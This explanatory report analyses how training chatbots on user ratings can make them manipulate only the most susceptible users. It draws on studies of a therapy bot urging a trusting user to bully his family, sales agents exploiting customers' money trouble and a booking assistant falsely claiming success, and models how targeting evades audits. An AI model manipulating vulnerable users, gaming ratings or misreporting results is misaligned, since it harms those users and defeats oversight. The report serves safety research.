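# Why reward maximization concentrates manipulation on the most susceptible users

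## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Companies often train chatbots, video feeds and other AI systems on their users' reactions, such as clicks, time spent, and thumbs up or down. The training adjusts the system to get more good reactions, which it can do by being useful, but also by flattering, misleading or pressuring people. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems come to cause harm and how to prevent it, ask what happens in such training when some users are much easier to influence than others.

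*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) illustrates the worry with two users of a therapy chatbot. Both are named Mateo, and both are 35, married and own a restaurant. Each sends the same message, saying that he has yelled at his sous chef again, has snapped at his wife, and wants to get his anger under control before he loses everything. The chatbot also has a stored profile of each man, and the profiles differ in two lines. One Mateo is receptive to feedback about his anger and willing to explore its causes, while the other is susceptible to the chatbot's suggestions and believes its advice is infallible. The chatbot praises the receptive Mateo for his courage and asks him where the anger comes from. It tells the trusting Mateo that his staff and family are weak and incompetent, that he should yell at them more often,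 and that his wife needs to be more submissive.

The two men and their near-identical profiles are invented for illustration. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by a language model. Only 2% of those users would reward bad advice. Unlike the two men's profiles, the profiles in the training data differed from one another in every respect.

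The claim is that an AI system that learns from ratings or engagement can gain by manipulating people, and that it gains most by manipulating only those who show signs of being susceptible. This holds when manipulation raises some people's ratings more easily than others' and the system can observe signs of the difference. The system then treats everyone else properly, so the harm falls on a small group and averages over all users barely change.

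A *susceptible* user is someone who can be led by harmful means to give higher ratings or engage more (Williams and colleagues say "gameable"). A *resistant* user rates a manipulative reply lower than an honest one. A *cue* is anything the system can observe that correlates with susceptibility, such as a line in a profile, a turn of phrase or an earlier message. The *reward gain* from a user is how much measured reward rises when the system manipulates that user instead of replying honestly.

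### Reward, policy and training on ratings

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes its behaviour so as to receive more of it. The system's rule for choosing an action, given what it can observe, is its *policy*. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards over some number of steps $H$, the *horizon*:

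$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the reward function. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far plus any stored memory of the user, the action is a reply, and the reward is some measure of how good the reply was.

That measure has usually come from paid annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several replies to the same prompt. The developer fits a model that predicts their preferences, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the model rates highly. Ordinary users, by contrast, see one reply and click thumbs up, thumbs down or, most of the time, nothing. Williams and colleagues list three reasons for a company to train on user ratings: the data are free, satisfied users come back, and the system can adapt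 to each person. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on how malicious ratings can corrupt a model, reports that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new user feedback.

For this claim, the important difference between the two sources is what information the chatbot has about the rater. A model in training normally has no information about individual annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, point out that it therefore cannot exploit one annotator's quirks and can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. They note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves and so reveal information about themselves. With user ratings, the person who rates the reply is the same person who appears in the profile and the conversation. Micah Carroll, a co-author, told researchers in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*,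 that any memory or information about a specific rater lets a model exploit that rater's particular weaknesses.

Developers rarely let a model chase reward without restraint. A common restraint is the *KL penalty*, which keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the two models distribute their replies. It is zero when they reply with the same probabilities and grows as the trained model favours replies that the starting model would seldom give. Suppose that the starting model tells a man like Mateo to yell at his staff once in a thousand tries. Making that advice near certain costs about $\beta \ln 1000$, or $6.9\beta$, in that conversation,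 so the complete switch is worthwhile only if the rating rises by more than about that amount.

This penalty depends on distance from the starting model and not on harm, so a wise reply and a cruel one incur the same penalty if the starting model was equally unlikely to give them. The penalty is zero in every conversation where the trained model still answers as the starting model did, so a policy that changes its replies to only a few users incurs it only in conversations with those users.

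### Why ratings can reward influence

A system that maximizes people's own ratings can work against them, because its actions can change those ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a toy example about a man called Bob. At every step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes such content and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system stops showing him the content, he drifts back to his original state.

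Taking zero as the reward for leaving Bob alone, a system that shows him conspiracies at every one of $H$ steps collects

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Influencing Bob breaks even over two steps, is 100 ahead over three, and is 800 ahead over ten. This matches the paper's result that influencing Bob at every step is the best policy for any horizon longer than two. The system needs no ill will or goal beyond Bob's ratings to do this, because it sums the ratings as Bob gives them, and he gives better ones once he has been influenced.

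Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from engagement have roughly this structure, because each click comes from the user as he is after seeing what the system has already shown him. They also prove a more general result for a class of simple cases in which influence is permanent. If the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best the system can get without it, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough.

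A short horizon, the obvious remedy, works in Bob's case but not in general. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gains a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Calling Bob's outcome bad is also philosophically difficult, because the original Bob wants no conspiracies ever and the influenced Bob wants them always, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers, with a different story, can describe influence that looks welcome. The manipulation discussed in this report is easier to judge, since advice to bully one's family or go back to heroin is harmful on almost any view.

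Mateo's case also doesn't require a long horizon, because each therapy conversation in the experiment consists of a single reply and the susceptible user rewards flattery immediately. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, meaning that the system earns positive feedback in ways that don't serve the user. They distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to what a person values, which are closer to what happens to Bob. Both can happen because a high rating doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

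The example with Bob has only one user, so it can't show which users a system would manipulate. If we add a second user, Ana, who keeps disliking conspiracy content however much of it she sees, then trying to influence users increases reward with Bob but reduces it with Ana. A system that can tell them apart therefore gets more reward by treating them differently.

### Concentrated behaviour and concentrated harm

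"Manipulation concentrates on the susceptible" can mean two things. *Concentration of behaviour* means that the system manipulates some users and treats the others properly. *Concentration of harm* means that most of the damage falls on a few users, whether or not the system treats them differently. The two often occur together, but they don't have to.

Imagine a shopping chatbot with 100 users, two of whom trust it completely. In one version, it gives all 100 the same misleading pitch for a worthless $500 course. Only the two trusting users buy it, so they bear the whole loss even though the chatbot treated everyone the same way. In another version, the chatbot is honest with 98 users but talks the two trusting ones into posting false five-star reviews of a useless $10 app. The reviews lead the other 98 to buy it, so they bear the loss even though the chatbot manipulated only the two reviewers.

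| What the chatbot does | Whom it manipulates | Who loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading pitch for the course to everyone | All 100 | 2 users, $500 each |
| Pressure on two users to post false reviews | 2 users | 98 users, $10 each |
| Misleading pitch for the course to the two trusting users only | 2 users | 2 users, $500 each |

The last row shows the situation the claim describes. Users lose the same amount of money as in the top row, where everyone gets the pitch and any inspector who tries the chatbot will see it. But the pitch is much harder to find in the last row, because only two users get it.

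The distinction also affects what evidence can show. A survey finding that a few people suffer most from a chatbot is evidence of concentrated harm, but the chatbot could still treat all its users alike. The Mateo experiment shows selective behaviour directly, but any harm has to be inferred because its users are simulated.

### The four links of the claim

The claim holds only if people differ in susceptibility, cues reveal the difference, the model learns in training to find and use those cues, and averages across users don't show the resulting concentration of manipulation.

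If all users responded to manipulation in the same way, a system would gain by manipulating everyone or no one. Williams and colleagues give an example of the first case. A booking assistant tries to reserve a table, the reservation tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the assistant learns to say that the booking went through. Nearly any user will be pleased until they discover that they have no reservation, so the system has no need to single out a minority. They argue that therapy is different, since many real people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to do something they know is bad for them. That is plausible, but they built it into their simulated users as an assumption, so evidence for it has to come from studies of real people.

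A system needs cues that distinguish susceptible users from resistant ones to treat them differently. Without such cues, it must reply to both in the same way and weigh the gain from susceptible users against the loss from resistant ones. Williams and colleagues accordingly say that the incentive to target depends partly on how easy susceptible users are to identify. Chatbots that remember their users have many such cues. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for learning what each person wants, acknowledges that such a system could tailor manipulation to one person's emotional vulnerabilities.

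A single sentence can be enough of a cue. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal and matched pairs of customer messages, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for the option they had to sell. One assistant, told to promote a $150 travel voucher over a $420 refund, recommended the voucher to a customer and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

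The average effects across the nine open-source models were moderate. Disclosing money trouble raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points over the matched message, and disclosing distress raised it by 6.7. Customers who admitted that they knew little got slightly less exploitation than those who claimed knowledge, and having no one to talk to made no difference. However, the models were following an instruction and had not been trained on these customers' ratings. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that models can act on a cue, but not whether training on ratings would lead them to do so.

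A policy that flatters the trusting Mateo and counsels the other one may earn the highest possible reward, but training might not find it, because training can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce. The starting model in the experiment had been through safety training and almost never gave harmful advice in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues relied on random variation in its replies to produce the rare ones that scored well, and they say that success was not a given. Training did succeed in the run with 2% susceptible users. Experiments are needed to find out how much that result depends on the set-up, because the incentive alone doesn't determine it.

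The last link is that testing can miss the harm. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a chatbot gives harmful advice to all of them but behaves well with everyone else. Its average rate of harmful replies is 2%, the same as for a chatbot that gives every user harmful advice one time in fifty. A tester who poses as 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of never posing as a susceptible one ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). In remarks reproduced by Slashdot, Carroll said that the "vast majority of users would only see reasonable answers" and that only the company would be able to detect the harmful conversations. A tester who included the trusting Mateo's profile could catch the behaviour quickly, but would have to know which traits to include.

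## A model with two kinds of user

Whether a chatbot gains by singling out trusting users like Mateo depends on how many of them there are, how much they reward manipulation, how much everyone else punishes it, and how well the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. A simple model with two kinds of user shows how these quantities combine. The derivations and worked numbers below are original but use two standard results, the Bayes decision rule and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

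Suppose that a share $p$ of users is susceptible and the rest are resistant. In each conversation, the system gives either an honest reply or a manipulative one. An honest reply earns a baseline reward of zero from every user. A manipulative reply raises a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lowers a resistant user's by $c$, where $g$ and $c$ are positive.

### When the system can't tell users apart

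Without cues, the system has to follow the same rule with everyone. If it manipulates each user with probability $m$, its expected reward per user is

$$m\,[\,pg - (1-p)c\,]$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $m$, so the best choice is to manipulate everyone if the bracket is positive and no one if it is negative. Manipulating everyone therefore pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If susceptible users reward manipulation as much as resistant users punish it ($g = c$), manipulating everyone increases average reward only when more than half of users are susceptible. If the gain is nine times the loss, more than 10% must be susceptible. With 2% susceptible, the gain must be more than 49 times the loss, which is hard to achieve on an ordinary rating scale. Even a susceptible user whose rating rises from 1 to 10 on a ten-point scale adds only 9 points, so resistant users would each have to take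 off less than about 0.18 points.

Doctors face the same kind of choice when they have no more tests to run and must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic answer, which is that the doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1 + B/H)$. Here $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing $B$ with $g$ and $H$ with $c$ gives $c/(g+c)$.

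The general rule is to choose the action with the best expected result, given how likely each possibility is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies this rule to programs that sort examples into classes, and points out that the best action can be one that suits the less likely class. A bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much. Similarly, if $g$ is nine times $c$, a system gains on average by manipulating a user who is 80% likely to be resistant.

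### When cues reveal susceptibility

With perfect cues, the system can manipulate every susceptible user and no one else. Its expected reward is then $pg$ per user, which is positive however small $p$ is. The loss $c$ no longer matters, because no resistant user receives a manipulative reply.

Real cues are noisy. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a user who shows cue $x$ is susceptible. Manipulating that user brings an expected gain of $q(x)g - (1-q(x))c$, so it pays when

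$$q(x) > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

The threshold is the same as before, but the probability for this particular user has replaced the share in the whole population. Bayes' rule links the two:

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{susceptible})}{P(x \mid \text{resistant})}$$

The last factor is the cue's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the cue is among susceptible users than among resistant ones. Combining the two formulas shows how large it must be for manipulation to pay:

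$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{c}{g}$$

With $p$ = 2% and $g = c$, manipulation raises expected reward only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 49. Among 10,000 users, 200 are susceptible. If a cue appears in 90% of susceptible users and 1% of resistant ones, its likelihood ratio is 90, so the system manipulates the 180 susceptible and 98 resistant users who show it. These 278 people are about 2.8% of all users, and some 65% of them are susceptible. If the cue appears in 5% of resistant users instead, its likelihood ratio falls to 18. Now 490 resistant users show it along with the 180 susceptible ones, and the system gets the highest expected reward by being honest with everyone.

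| What the system can observe | Users it could single out | Share of them susceptible | Total reward from manipulating them, if $g = c = 1$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue | 200 | 100% | +200 | Manipulate the 200 |
| Cue with 90% hits, 1% false alarms | 278 | 65% | +82 | Manipulate the 278 |
| Cue with 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 670 | 27% | −310 | Honest with everyone |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2% | −9,600 | Honest with everyone |

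A small change in the false-alarm rate therefore determines whether anyone is at risk. The relative size of gain and loss matters just as much. If susceptible users reward manipulation three times as strongly as resistant users punish it, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%, and the cue with 5% false alarms becomes accurate enough for the system to act on. The system then manipulates 670 people, nearly three-quarters of them resistant. A high gain from each susceptible user thus makes manipulation more widespread and less targeted, a trade-off that scammers also face when they choose whom to pursue.

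Rarity offers some protection when cues are noisy. As susceptible users become rarer, the likelihood ratio needed rises roughly in proportion to $1/p$, and at one user in a thousand it must exceed 999. The cue with 1% false alarms is no longer good enough when fewer than about 1.1% of users are susceptible.

A cue that works in an experiment with an even mix of susceptible and resistant users may not work in a realistic population. By the same calculation, a user who shows a cue with a likelihood ratio of 9 has a 90% chance of being susceptible in an even mix, but only about a 16% chance when 2% of users are susceptible. Elkan proves a general formula for converting such probabilities from one base rate to another. With an even mix and $g = c$, manipulating users who show a cue raises expected reward even if the cue is only slightly more common among susceptible users.

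A cue doesn't need to be related to gullibility, because the formula contains only how often the cue appears in each group. Williams and colleagues tested this by giving the two groups profiles that differed only in favourite colour. Susceptible users owned red things, such as a lucky armband, and resistant users owned blue things, such as a stress ball. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the profiles described susceptible users as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

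A user's writing style can also indicate which type they are. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models on simulated users of both types. In a therapy setting, the prompt listed character traits that marked some users as insecure and easily persuaded. In two other settings, on risky personal choices and on politics, the models had to infer the type from how the user wrote. For example, a message about taking up smoking might seek approval or ask for healthier options. Removing a "gullible" label from a stored profile would not remove these cues from the user's messages.

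### How much the cues are worth

With perfect cues the system earns $pg$ per user. Without cues it earns either zero, by being honest with everyone, or $pg - (1-p)c$, by manipulating everyone, whichever is larger. The value of perfect cues is the difference:

$$V = pg - \max\{0,\; pg-(1-p)c\} = \min\{pg,\; (1-p)c\}$$

The two terms correspond to different effects on users. When susceptible users are rare, a system without cues is honest with everyone. Cues increase manipulation because the system can then target the few susceptible users, which adds $pg$ to its reward. When susceptible users are common, a system without cues manipulates everyone. Cues then reduce manipulation because the system can leave the resistant users alone, which avoids a loss of $(1-p)c$.

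Cues are most valuable when $p$ equals the threshold $c/(g+c)$, because a system without them then loses the most by treating everyone alike. With $g = c = 1$ rating point, perfect cues add half a point per user when half of users are susceptible, but only 0.02 points when 2% are. At 2%, the cue with 1% false alarms adds about 0.008 points.

A developer could easily overlook such a change. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer would need about 80,000 ratings of each version of the chatbot for a difference of 0.02 to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the developer would see only a slight rise in satisfaction, which looks like an improvement.

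Even a gain this small can affect what the system learns if the system can recognize susceptible users, because it can change its replies to them alone and give up nothing elsewhere. The gain would be too small if the system had to give up something to get it, such as good replies to the other 98% of users.

### Why rarity gives no protection at the optimum

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so it might seem to prevent such a small gain from having any effect. Writing the training objective as a sum over contexts shows why it doesn't. If $\mu(x)$ is how often a context $x$ (a particular profile and conversation so far) occurs, training maximizes

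$$\sum_x \mu(x)\left[\,\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $y$ stands for a possible reply and $r(x,y)$ for its expected reward. The bracket for one context involves only the replies in that context. If the policy can change those replies without affecting any others, the best overall policy is the one that makes each bracket as large as possible separately. The frequency $\mu(x)$ multiplies the whole bracket, reward and penalty alike, so it has no effect on which replies are best. A context that occurs once in a million conversations has the same best replies as it would have if it occurred in half of them.

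The maximum for each context has a well-known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calls this the standard solution and uses it to compare ways of improving a model's reasoning. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing chatbots' replies, derives the same formula for a single fixed prompt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory and reinforcement learning between 2005 and 2010, and says that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

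With two possible replies, dividing the formula for the manipulative reply by the formula for the honest one removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{manipulate})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{manipulate})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gain from manipulation in that context. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for cues, with the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on new information. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops the parallel, treating the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

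Suppose the starting model manipulates a susceptible user once in 10,000 conversations, manipulation gains 1 point, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It raises the odds of manipulation from 1 to 9,999 to about 2.2 to 1, so the best policy manipulates susceptible users in about 69% of conversations. If a resistant user takes off 1 point for manipulation, the same factor divides the starting odds, and manipulation falls to about one conversation in 220 million.

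The share $p$ does not appear in this calculation, so as long as the system can recognize susceptible users, the best policy manipulates them 69% of the time whether they make up half of all users or one in a million. Changing the other quantities one at a time shows that they matter a great deal.

| Starting probability of manipulation | Reward gain | Penalty weight | Probability under the best policy |
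|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.2% |

Safety training that makes manipulation a hundred times rarer initially cuts the final rate among susceptible users from 69% to about 2%. Doubling the penalty weight lowers it slightly more, but also limits every useful change from training. Neither measure is reliable if the gain is larger, because the odds of manipulation grow exponentially with the gain. At a gain of 2 points, even a model that initially manipulates one time in a million ends up manipulating susceptible users almost every time.

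These figures aren't predictions for a particular chatbot. Williams and colleagues also set a parameter called beta to 0.1, but they trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples labelled good or bad and doesn't directly maximize the objective above. Their simulated users gave ratings from 1 to 10, so a gain of 1 would have been small.

Noisy cues bring $p$ back into the calculation, because $\Delta$ is then an average over the two types of user who might be present:

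$$\Delta(x) = q(x)\,g - (1-q(x))\,c$$

A user who shows the cue with 1% false alarms is 65% likely to be susceptible. With $g = c = 1$, the average gain from manipulating such a user is about 0.3 points instead of 1. The best policy under the KL penalty manipulates these users only about 0.2% of the time, whereas the system would manipulate all 278 of them without the penalty. If the system is 95% sure that a user is susceptible, the rate under the penalty rises to 45%. The penalty therefore protects people the system is unsure about, and the rarity of susceptible users adds to that uncertainty. It does much less for people who are easy to recognize, such as the trusting Mateo.

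### Probing users over several turns

A system that starts without cues can sometimes create them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is trying to give up smoking, and it asks whether one cigarette on a hard day would be so bad. If 90% of susceptible users welcome the question and only 10% of resistant ones do, a welcoming answer has a likelihood ratio of 9. That is short of the 49 needed, but likelihood ratios multiply when the answers to different questions are independent within each group, so two welcoming answers give 81, which is enough.

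The number of questions needed therefore grows slowly as susceptible users become rarer. With $g = c$, a system needs two welcoming answers when 2% of users are susceptible, four when one in a thousand is, and seven when one in a million is. In practice it would probably need more, because a person's answers to similar questions tend to be correlated, so each further answer reveals less.

Questions of this kind can lower ratings, and most people who receive them are resistant. With 10,000 users, the system asks everyone the first question and asks the second only of the 1,160 people who welcomed the first. Of these, 162 susceptible users and 98 resistant ones welcome both. Manipulating each of those users once gains a net 64 points if $g = c = 1$. Finding them takes 11,160 questions, so probing raises the total rating only if each question lowers it by less than about 0.006 points on average.

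Probing becomes more worthwhile if the system talks to the same people repeatedly. Over 100 later replies to each person it has singled out, the gain grows to 6,400 points, which outweighs the loss from probing even if each question lowers the reward by more than half a point. A companion chatbot with a long memory therefore has a much stronger incentive to probe than a help desk that handles each customer once.

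A manipulative reply can also serve as the test. The system could manipulate every user once, see who reacts well, and be honest with the others from then on. If the first reaction reveals a user's type for certain, the expected reward over $T$ replies per user is

$$pgT - (1-p)c$$

With $p$ = 2% and $g = c$, this is positive when each user receives 50 or more replies. The chatbot then manipulates every user at first and concentrates on the susceptible ones only later. A tester who has one short conversation with the chatbot at the start would have a good chance of seeing the manipulation.

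All of this requires training to give the first reply credit for later rewards. A system that learns only from each reply's immediate rating has no incentive to ask a question that lowers that rating, but it can still use whatever people reveal in normal conversation. When Williams and colleagues removed the stored profiles and wrote opening messages that revealed little, their model distinguished the two groups poorly in conversations with one reply but well in conversations with two. It also learned to target susceptible users when the two groups' openings were identical, though it often made mistakes.

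Those runs used an even mix of users, so weak cues were enough for manipulation to increase expected reward. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the mix, because the expected reward of harmful behaviour depends on the base rate when the user's type is uncertain. They also tried training over up to ten turns, which would give probing more time to increase reward. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the result is only limited evidence that longer conversations are safe.

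### When the effect fails

The effect fails most directly when the system has no cues and no opportunity to probe. It then has to treat everyone alike, and with 2% of users susceptible it will be honest unless the gain is more than 49 times the loss. A chatbot that has no memory and gives one reply per person comes closest to this, but only if people's messages don't reveal their type. With a KL penalty and no cues, the amount of manipulation still depends on its average reward across all users, so resistant users protect susceptible ones by rating manipulation badly.

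That protection disappears if the system loses no reward by manipulating resistant users. When $c$ is zero, the threshold is zero too, so any chance that a user is susceptible makes manipulation worthwhile. Elkan describes the equivalent in classification: if false alarms carry no extra penalty, the best policy is to label every example positive. If resistant users like the manipulative reply, as with the booking assistant that hid its errors, the system gains reward from them as well. In both cases the system can manipulate everyone, so its behaviour isn't concentrated on susceptible users, although the harm may still be. If resistant users are merely indifferent, however, a system with a KL penalty and good cues would leave clearly resistant users alone, because manipulating them incurs the penalty and gains no reward.

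An honest reply may also earn as much reward as a manipulative one. In that case $\Delta$ is zero even for a susceptible user, and the best policy under a KL penalty manipulates no more often than the starting model did. This is realistic because people rate replies for many reasons. Eshuijs and colleagues designed their settings so that safe replies could also earn high ratings from susceptible users. They found that asking the user a question raised the rating in both advice settings, while a plain refusal lowered it in every setting. An honest reply can reduce manipulation even if it earns less than the manipulative one. In the example with a gain of 1 point, raising the honest reply's reward by half a point cuts manipulation of susceptible users from 69% to 1.5%.

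The argument about separate contexts also assumes that the policy can give different replies to different users. A language model uses the same weights in every conversation, so an adjustment that makes it flatter one person can make it flatter others. If it can't separate the two groups, it will act like a system without cues, even when their profiles contain them. A limited learner may ignore small groups. Elkan gives the example of decision trees, which classify cases through a series of tests. Standard software simplifies a tree by cutting branches that seem to add little, and when one class is rare, it often reduces the whole tree to a single rule that puts every case in the common class. Such a tree would never single out 2% of users. Larger language models are less likely to be limited in this way. Eshuijs and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and conclude that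 the larger ones were better at detecting subtle signals such as a validation-seeking tone.

Training can't reinforce manipulation that the model never produces. If 2% of users are susceptible and the starting model manipulates them once in 10,000 conversations, the first such reply comes after 500,000 conversations on average. If half of users are susceptible, it comes after 20,000. A small experiment could easily end before then, but a popular chatbot that keeps learning from its users would eventually produce one. The wait may be shorter than these figures suggest, because the model can reach manipulation through smaller changes. Some of these, such as slightly warmer agreement with a bad plan, are common from the start and already earn slightly better ratings.

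## Degrees of susceptibility and penalties set on the average

Susceptibility to flattery and pressure varies by degree. Most people yield a little and a few yield a lot, and a chatbot can apply either tactic mildly or strongly. A model that varies both susceptibility and the strength of manipulation shows how harm spreads across users, and how that harm changes when a developer penalizes its average over all users. The model's numbers illustrate the reasoning and aren't estimates for real people.

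### A scale in place of two types

Let $s$ be a user's susceptibility and $a$ the strength of the manipulation. Manipulation raises the user's rating by $sa$ and costs the system $a^2/2$, so the reward gain is

$$sa - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

The cost represents anything that discourages strong manipulation, such as the KL penalty, which grows roughly with the square of the change in behaviour when that change is small. The reward gain is largest when $a = s$, so the system manipulates more susceptible people more strongly.

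Suppose the harm to the user is also $sa$, meaning that manipulation hurts people in proportion to how far it moves them. At the best strength, the harm is $s^2$. A user who is ten times as susceptible as another suffers 100 times the harm, because the system pushes ten times as hard and a push of any given strength has ten times the effect.

Now let 98% of users have $s = 0.1$ and 2% have $s = 1$. A system that can't tell them apart has to use one strength for everyone, and the best strength is the average susceptibility, 0.118.

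| | One strength for everyone | Strength fitted to each user |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each highly susceptible user | 0.118 | 1 |
| Harm to each ordinary user | 0.0118 | 0.01 |
| Average harm | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| Share of all harm that falls on the 2% | 17% | 67% |

Fitting the strength to each user doubles the average harm and moves most of it onto the 2%. The other 98% suffer slightly less than before, so they would have reason to prefer this system even though it does more harm overall.

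With one strength for everyone, average harm is the square of the average susceptibility $s$. With strength fitted to each person, it is the average of $s^2$, which is larger by exactly the variance of $s$, a measure of how much people differ. If the available cues explain only half of that variance, average harm rises by half as much.

The concentration depends on a few people being far more susceptible than the rest. If the 2% had $s = 0.5$ instead of 1, they would bear 34% of the harm under fitted strength.

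This concentration also depends on ratings continuing to rise as manipulation gets stronger. Suppose each further push adds less than the one before, so that the rating gain and the harm are both $s(1 - e^{-a})$ instead of $sa$. The 2% then bear about half of the harm instead of two-thirds. Rating scales also have a maximum, which limits the gain. If no rating can rise by more than 0.25, the system stops pushing a highly susceptible user at that limit, and the 2% bear 34% of the harm. Manipulating someone who already gives every reply full marks doesn't increase the reward, however gullible they are.

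A small fixed penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose the system loses 0.01 points for any manipulation, however mild, because users sometimes notice it. Manipulating an ordinary user would gain it only 0.005 points before the penalty, so it does not manipulate him. Manipulating a highly susceptible user would gain it 0.5, so all of the harm falls on the 2% of users who are highly susceptible.

### Penalties and caps on average harm

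A developer who can measure harm might subtract $\lambda$ times the average harm from the training objective. For each user, the system then maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,sa - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

and the best strength falls from $s$ to $(1-\lambda)s$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the harm to every user halves and the 2% still bear 67% of it. An accurate average penalty therefore reduces harm in this model without moving it towards or away from susceptible users.

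The reduction is even because the model assumes that rating gain and harm rise in proportion to susceptibility. When they don't, the system first reduces the manipulation that yields the least reward per unit of measured harm. For example, a cap might limit total harm to 20 units across 1,000 users, 20 of them highly susceptible, which is an average of 0.02 units per user.

| | Gain and harm per susceptible user | Gain and harm per ordinary user | Whom the system manipulates under the cap |
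|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm | 3 points, 1 unit | 0.5 points, 1 unit | All 20 susceptible users |
| Susceptible users are hurt far more | 3 points, 10 units | 0.5 points, 0.5 units | 40 ordinary users |

In the top row, the system gets six times as much reward per unit of harm from susceptible users as from ordinary ones, so it uses the whole allowance on them. In the bottom row, it gets only 0.3 points per unit from susceptible users and 1 point per unit from ordinary ones, so the cap protects susceptible users. A cap on average harm concentrates manipulation on susceptible users only if they yield more reward per unit of measured harm and the system can recognize them.

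How a developer measures harm often determines which row applies. Encouraging a recovering addict to use heroin is much worse than encouraging most people to skip the gym. If the developer simply counts harmful replies, the two count equally, and the top row applies even when the true harm is closer to the bottom one.

A cap on average harm can also fail to protect a small group that a fixed penalty would protect. Suppose manipulating a susceptible user earns 3 points of reward and causes one unit of harm. A penalty of 4 points per unit makes the manipulation reduce total reward, whether such users are common or rare. A cap of 0.02 units per user on average lets the system manipulate every susceptible user if they make up no more than 2% of the population. Training methods often enforce a cap through a penalty whose weight rises while average harm is too high and falls once it is low enough.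 When the harmed group is small, the weight can fall to zero while the harm continues.

Developers of language models use caps of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximizes helpfulness while limiting expected harmfulness. The paper adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

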